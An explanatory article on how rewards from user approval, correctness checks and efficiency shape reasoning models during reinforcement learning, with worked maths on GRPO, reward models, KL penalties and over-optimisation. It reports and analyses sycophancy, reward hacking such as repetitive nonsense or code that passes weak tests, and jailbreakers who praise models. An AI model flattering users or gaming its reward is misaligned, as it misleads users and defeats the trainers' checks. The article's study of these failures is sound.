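# Rewarding reasoning models for user approval, correct answers and efficiency

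## How does a reward train a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which can depend on whether people liked the response, whether the answer was correct, how much computation the response took, or some mixture of these.

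### From tokens to a policy

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the later stages of language-model training describes how a model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this to produce a whole response. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a rule that does this a policy. They write it π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that training changes.

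Lambert's *Lecture 5* illustrates a chain of thought with an easy question, the sum of all primes below 20. An ordinary model lists the eight primes and states the total. A reasoning model first goes through the numbers one by one, rejecting 4 because it is 2 × 2, and keeps a running total that ends in 58 + 19 = 77. It then gives 77 as its answer. On hard problems, the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens.

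Reinforcement learning usually comes late in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models by taking a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then running reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning gives the model text to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning only gives it a score for text it has written itself. This means nobody has to write out the ideal chain of thought, but what the model learns at this stage depends entirely on the score.

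### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the form of training step that the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its reasoning model R1. Its name is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The software takes a question and has the current policy write a group of G responses to it. It scores each one, which gives rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>. Then it computes the advantage of each response, meaning how much better that response scored than the others in its group:

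$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Finally, the software adjusts θ to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

A model gives four answers to the primes question, one of them correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433. Dividing by it gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. If it divides the squared deviations by three instead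 of four, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5. The ranking is the same either way, and the four advantages still sum to zero.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong answer has one of −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, while each of eight successes among sixteen has an advantage of 1. Training therefore shifts the policy strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure.

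When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The policy then learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore sample each problem several times before training and keep those that the model solves roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

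GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average because a reward of 1 alone doesn't show whether the question was easy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead compares the reward with a prediction from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. Dropping that network saves memory and computation, but GRPO needs many responses to each question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. At each step of R1's training, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses in all (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

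GRPO limits the size of each change to the policy. It compares a response's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio between them passes a set bound in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. In the basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so when a response reaches the right answer despite a false step, training reinforces the false step along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gives more detailed feedback but needs a model that can evaluate the steps.

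### Where the number comes from

The training process described so far is the same whatever the reward measures. The same software will raise the probability of polite, correct or short answers, depending on the source the developer chooses for the score.

Human judgement is the older source of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The annotator picks the one that describes Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more, over the one in which light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". People cannot compare every response that a policy writes in training, so developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. Its prediction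 serves as the reward.

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response i has a score r<sub>i</sub> and the probability that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of P for each pair. If the model scores the Rayleigh answer 2 points higher than the other and the annotator prefers it, the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator prefers the other answer, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

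A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. GRPO suits such scores well because it subtracts the group mean, which removes any constant added to every score.

A choice between two answers measures relative preference, so the chosen answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It only has to be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other, and both may be false. Such a choice is one kind of approval signal, meaning evidence that a person liked a response. Another is a thumbs-up or heart reaction from an ordinary user. The judge can also be a model. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared.

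Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer. For the primes question, a few lines of code extract the final number and compare it with 77. For a request to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the function and checks whether the tenth number is 55. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) write the objective as the expected value of an indicator that equals one when the final answer y matches the known answer y*, and zero otherwise. The formula does not score the chain of thought that comes before y, so the policy can write any intermediate text that makes a correct answer more likely.

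Another kind of reward, the efficiency reward, favours responses that use fewer tokens, take less time or cost less money. A computer can measure all three without asking anyone. Lambert calls the sharp line between RLHF and RLVR a teaching device and says that training now mixes several kinds of reward.

### Proxies and the KL penalty

Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality the designers want. A school uses a proxy when it judges its pupils' understanding by their exam marks. This works well enough until someone tries to raise the marks themselves, and reinforcement learning optimizes very strongly for its proxy. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of finished calls might hang up on difficult customers.

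Reward models can be hacked because they are trained on a limited range of text, and their scores may mean nothing outside that range. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how a policy can exploit such flaws until it produces nonsensical text. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of output that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. The general name for the problem is over-optimisation, which means training on a proxy past the point where the wanted quality stops rising with it. Lambert describes how such a run seems to be going well because the training reward keeps rising, even though performance on independent tests peaks and then falls.

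The usual defence is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of a reference model, often a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy produces more text that the reference model would rarely produce. A response ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, and the coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to offset that. A long string of "Javascript" is extremely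 improbable under a sensible reference model, so it would need a very high reward to offset the penalty for producing it often.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. GRPO instead puts the penalty in the training objective, to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. The penalty's weight, β, is a matter of judgement: *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced R1's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step stretch rather than over the whole run. Lambert reports that developers who train on single-turn mathematics usually set β to zero because they consider a checked answer harder to over-optimise than a predicted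 preference, though some have brought the penalty back to stabilise long training runs in which the model uses tools.

The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether towards better reasoning or towards nonsense. It also cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

### Why developers want more than one signal

A model can learn to reach correct answers through reasoning that is hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone, solved difficult problems in chains of thought that sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Correctness also can't be the reward for every request, since a meal plan or an email has no single correct answer. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason on everyday requests, using a reward model of human preferences, and compared them with openly available models of similar size that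 had learned to reason mainly on mathematics. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across tests of chat and creative writing. The comparison favours the models trained on everyday requests, because their training was much closer to the tests, but it is still some evidence that skill at checkable problems doesn't automatically carry over to everything else.

Approval has the opposite weakness, because a pleasant answer can be false and people do not always notice or mind. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, for example by praising a hopeless business plan. Lambert traces it to preference data that gives too much weight to supportive, confident answers and too little to accurate ones. A policy trained on such data becomes sycophantic because sycophantic answers score well.

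An answer can be correct and please the user but still take too long or cost too much. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek allowed each response up to 32,768 tokens. That limit may be sensible for an olympiad problem, but it is far more than the sum of eight primes needs. A reward for correctness alone gives a correct solution a 1 whether it is short or very long. User approval is a poor substitute for measuring time and cost directly, because users want their answers sooner but, as Lambert observes, since the rise of reasoning models they can also take a very quick reply as a sign of a less intelligent model.

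In May 2025, OpenAI listed the questions it considers when choosing reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The list is open-ended and does not mention speed or cost. OpenAI added that both the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape how the trained model behaves. It published this account days after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic.

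## Why can a thumbs-up part from the quality of an answer?

A thumbs-up records that one person clicked a button at one moment. It would measure the quality of an answer if the people who click resembled those who don't, could tell whether the answer was right, knew what would result from using it, cared more about accuracy than about agreement, and clicked honestly. Each condition sometimes fails, and fixing one failure often doesn't fix another.

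### Who rates, and why

Few users rate answers, and those who do choose which answers to rate. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that satisfies 600 of them. If 2 per cent of the satisfied readers and 6 per cent of the others click a button, the developer receives 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down. Two thirds of the ratings are negative, even though most readers were satisfied. A larger audience doesn't correct this, since 10,000 readers would produce 120 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down at the same rates.

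Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied reactions that people type instead of click. They counted "Great job!" as positive feedback and a correction or a rephrased request as negative. They labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations from the public collections LMSYS, where people come to compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

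They then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations and examined the requests that led to praise. In both collections, these were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS came from people who were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it past its safety training) and praised it to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written of all, perhaps because those users were thanking the model for good work on a demanding task. The same praise can therefore be evidence of a good answer in one group of users and of a harmful answer in another.

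The jailbreakers used praise as a tactic, which is similar to malicious rating. Dishonest ratings have more effect when there are few honest ones. In the example of the 1,000 readers, 30 bad-faith upvotes would raise the total from 12 to 42, against 24 downvotes.

### What raters cannot check

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't easily judge the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how much this matters using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One reply corrects the user and explains why, and another agrees as convincingly as possible. To produce the second reply, the researchers had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

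Five crowd-workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers also scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model, trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

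The 95 per cent is not an estimate of how often flattery wins in everyday use, because the sycophantic replies were selected from thousands of candidates. They may also have beaten a bare correction partly because they were more detailed. However, reinforcement learning similarly searches for high-scoring replies. The crowd-workers had an advantage over real users, because they hadn't stated the misconception themselves.

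Users' expectations of the chatbot also affect how they judge its answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question would be hard for a chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was correct, while people who trusted chatbots and knew the topic tended to agree with the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users' satisfaction differed sharply between true answers, false answers and refusals, and that the size of the differences changed with the experimental condition. A satisfaction score therefore depends partly on the circumstances in which someone gave it.

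### Ratings before consequences

Some answers, such as investment tips or advice about a quarrel, can look excellent at first but are hard to judge until the user has acted on them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) uses a questionnaire in which people rate a chatbot, learn whether its answer was correct, and then rate it again. A thumbs-up button usually collects only the first kind of rating.

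Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read about a dilemma in which an online community had judged the protagonist to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the protagonist's behaviour or sided with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot, which the researchers made sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

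In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Compared with the other group, they were also more convinced that they (or the protagonist) had been right, by 62 per cent in the reading experiment and 25 per cent in the live one. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 and 10 per cent respectively.

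People reported these intentions straight after the exchange, and nobody checked who apologised later. In the live experiment, no outsider could say who had really been at fault, so the evidence of harm is weaker there than the evidence of a higher rating. But a developer would train on the higher rating. The behaviour was also common in models already in use. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

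### A small preference for agreement

Sharma and colleagues also used ordinary preference data to test whether people favour responses that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

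Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so people's preference for agreement was modest. Reinforcement learning can still turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour, as the mathematics below shows.

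More recent evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from versions trained only to predict text, but appeared in every version with later training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings alone are responsible.

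### How to train on a single thumbs-up

The Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a policy directly on such labels. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge an outcome against a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

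KTO first measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This number plays the part of the reward. The reference point, z<sub>0</sub>, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KTO subtracts z<sub>0</sub> from r<sub>θ</sub> to get a difference u, turns u into a value v for the response, and minimises a loss:

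$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(\beta u) & \text{for a liked response} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(-\beta u) & \text{for a disliked response} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v\right]$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficient β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set how much liked and disliked responses count, and λ<sub>y</sub> is whichever of the two applies.

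With β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, every response starts with a loss of 0.5 because r<sub>θ</sub> and z<sub>0</sub> are both zero. If training raises r<sub>θ</sub> to 10 for a liked response while z<sub>0</sub> stays near zero, the loss falls to about 0.27. If z<sub>0</sub> also rises to 10, because the policy has changed just as much everywhere else, the loss returns to 0.5. To lower the loss, the policy therefore has to become more likely to write the liked response in particular. Calculating z<sub>0</sub> exactly would be slow, so the software estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

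The two weights compensate for an imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If users give ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 for thumbs-down (λ<sub>U</sub>) and between 10 and 15 for thumbs-up (λ<sub>D</sub>), so that the thumbs-up count about as much in total as the thumbs-down, or somewhat more. The weights can't show what users who never clicked thought.

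KTO was compared with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 39.0 before either method, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, KTO's lead over DPO was only 0.4 points. In another experiment, KTO still beat DPO after up to 90 per cent of the liked responses were removed. Most of the labels came from splitting existing pairs and marking the winner as liked and the loser as disliked. The results therefore show that a policy can learn from unpaired labels, but not that ordinary users' clicks are good labels.

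KTO has some protection against careless clicks because an example has almost no effect on the policy where the S-curve is flat. With β at 0.1, a liked response whose r<sub>θ</sub> is 50 below the reference point affects the policy about 38 times less than one at the reference point. This helps when someone clicked the wrong button, but it also means the policy learns little from a good response that is unlike anything it normally writes, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. The protection also does little against a consistent bias. When thousands of users upvote flattery, flattery is an easy pattern to learn, and the loss treats it like any other quality that users liked. What a model learns from KTO therefore depends on what the labels record. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on the same loss to make reasoning models more factual.

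Liu and colleagues found that training a model towards responses real users had praised and away from ones they had criticised could make it worse, so they tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote each criticised answer twice, once using the user's complaint and once from scratch, and a reward model compared the two. The rewrite guided by the complaint won 48 per cent of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but 19 per cent when it was given only the original request. A complaint often adds something the user hadn't asked for at first, and a model trained on the original request doesn't have that information. Training on the content of complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

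### Why selection widens the gap

Even a rating that tracks quality fairly well can become a bad guide once training selects for it. Suppose the approval A that a response receives is the sum of its quality Q and its agreeableness B. Suppose too that Q and B are jointly normal across the responses a policy might write, which means that each follows a bell curve and any relation between them is a straight line. If a developer selects responses with one more point of approval, their average quality changes by

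$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A, Q)}{\text{Var}(A)} = \frac{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(Q, B)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(B) + 2\,\text{Cov}(Q, B)}$$

The variance, Var, measures how much a quantity varies. The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

If quality and agreeableness are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance of Q and B is zero and the result is 1/2. Each extra point of approval then comes with half a point of quality on average. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the most approved, that response will on average be 2.5 points above the mean in approval but only 1.25 points above it in quality.

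Now suppose agreeableness has a standard deviation of 2, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.6. The covariance of Q and B is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The top of the fraction is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the bottom is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so quality falls by about 0.08 points for each point of approval gained. The best-rated of 16 responses gains about 2.8 points of approval and loses 0.2 of quality. The best-rated of 1,000 gains 5.2 and loses 0.4, so the answer gets worse as the developer selects from more responses.

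A negative correlation between quality and agreeableness is plausible when a user has stated a false belief, because an accurate answer has to disagree. Over all prompts, good answers may well be the more agreeable ones. With these spreads, quality starts to fall when the correlation drops below −0.5. If agreeableness varied no more than quality did, quality would never fall in this model, so a developer needs to know how strongly users react to agreement as well as whether they like it.

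### How true reward rises and then falls

In the jointly normal case the relation is a straight line, so more selection either always helps or always hurts. In real training, more selection often helps at first and then hurts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

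They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. These curves fitted the gold score:

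$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β have different values in the two formulas, and neither is the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

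Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher gold scores. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The paper gives no clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

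Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shape. First, some of what raises the proxy score is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start. This is the independent case in the calculation above, and it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

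The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train the policy directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgments of the responses as the measure of true quality.

The gold-model experiment probably understates the error in rewarding user approval. All the error in the experiment arises because the proxy copies the gold model imperfectly. When the reward comes from users, even a perfect copy would predict only what users like, and users' own errors add to the proxy's. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they really want.

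### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let s be 1 if a response endorses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. With the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e<sup>r/β</sup> and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting change in the probability of endorsing the falsehood is

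$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, \, e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over responses from the reference model, and β is again the weight of the KL penalty. The policy becomes more sycophantic exactly when this covariance is positive.

Suppose the reference model endorses a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the reward model gives every endorsement one point more than every correction. The trained policy endorses the claim 54 per cent of the time with β at 1, 76 per cent with β at 0.5, and 96 per cent with β at 0.25. Only the strength of the training changes, while the one-point advantage for endorsement stays the same. The result also depends on how often the reference model endorses the claim. If it does so only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 0.5 raises that to about 7 per cent.

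Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user higher than accuracy. They collected prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

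This helps to explain why older results on sycophancy were mixed. Some kinds became less common when Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-n sampling, while others became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Both can happen if the reward model gives higher scores to agreement on some prompts and to correction on others.

Raters can teach the reward model to prefer agreement in two ways. They may prefer a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and mark the correction as wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but nearly every thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.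 In *Preference Data*, Lambert lists the same matter as an open question and notes the practical obstacle that a conversation can't continue in real time if someone else has to do the rating.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Early stopping means ending training near the peak of the true-reward curve. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because their gold model could easily score any answer. A developer who has only thumbs-up data can't find the peak without an independent test of quality. If approval and quality are negatively correlated from the start, as in the example with a correlation of −0.6, it is best not to train on approval at all.

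A KL penalty seems to work in much the same way. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the gold score at a given distance from the original policy stayed the same. A heavier penalty made training settle closer to that policy, but it also raised the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

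Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². The reference model then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a response with an error of at least a million. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand gains at least 1,000 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.02, though its other responses are no better than before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow an average gain of about 0.2.

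The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which they prove a much more hopeful result. That is somewhat reassuring about absurd outputs with huge scores, but less so about flattery. The errors in the covariance example were light-tailed too, and quality still fell because it was negatively correlated with agreeableness.

Another remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. The simplest method is to average the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes more cautious methods, which take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments showed that cautious methods can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the labels are noisy.

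Ensembles help only with errors that their members don't share. If each of k models has an error with variance v, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some kinds of reward hacking survived even then, because every model made similar mistakes. If users prefer answers that agree with them, that preference would affect every reward model trained on their ratings. A larger reward model, which helped in Gao's experiment, might learn that preference more accurately.

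Fresh data are more promising against the errors that appear late in training. A developer can periodically pause training, collect new judgements of the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model. If this happens k times over a total distance d, Gao's formula predicts a gain of βd log k in the final gold score, using the β from the reinforcement learning curve. The prediction assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which nobody had checked. New ratings from the same users would also contain the same preference for agreement.

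Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix, which was to put a request for truthful answers in front of the dialogue before the reward model scored it. Best-of-n sampling then chose less sycophantic responses than with the ordinary reward model. In a harder test, they sampled 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that the ordinary Claude 2 reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced that to about 25 per cent.

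Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim by the user. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the policy from becoming more sycophantic than the reference model. In the example where every endorsement earned one extra point, that penalty is one point. They didn't test it in training, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Applying the penalty requires detecting when a response agrees with the user, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. It also requires establishing that the user is wrong, which can't be done by counting thumbs-up.

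## What does a correctness reward measure, and what does it miss?

A correctness reward records whether an answer passed a particular verifier's check. Unlike a count of thumbs-up, the check tests whether the answer is right, but every kind of verifier passes some wrong answers or fails some right ones. A policy can learn to produce wrong answers that pass if they are easier to write than right ones.

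### How verifiers check answers, and where they go wrong

The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a stored one. This works well for a whole number, such as the 77 in the primes question, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Programs such as math-verify reduce the problem by parsing the mathematics before comparing it. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, still found such programs fragile when the answer was something like a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. They gathered 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the stored one. Human judgements agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of these cases. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often either checker is wrong in general.

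Matching can also reward an answer that the model never worked out. A random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can reason backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1 to 62.9 and the open model Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3 to 55.6. Some drop was likely even without guessing or backward reasoning, because producing an expression is harder than choosing one. The stored answer may also be wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model that rightly declines to answer a flawed question loses marks because of the labeller's mistake under any scoring scheme.

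For code, the verifier runs tests. The Fibonacci check described earlier, which tests only whether the tenth number is 55, would pass a function that returns 55 for every input. More tests make this trick harder, but they can't cover every input. Tests can also fail a correct program, for instance by requiring an output format that the task didn't specify.

Formal proof checking is much stricter. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program almost never accepts an invalid proof, but someone still has to translate the problem into the formal language and can make mistakes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic.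 If the translation contains a mistake like this, a valid proof can establish a different theorem from the one people wanted. A sound argument in plain English also earns no credit.

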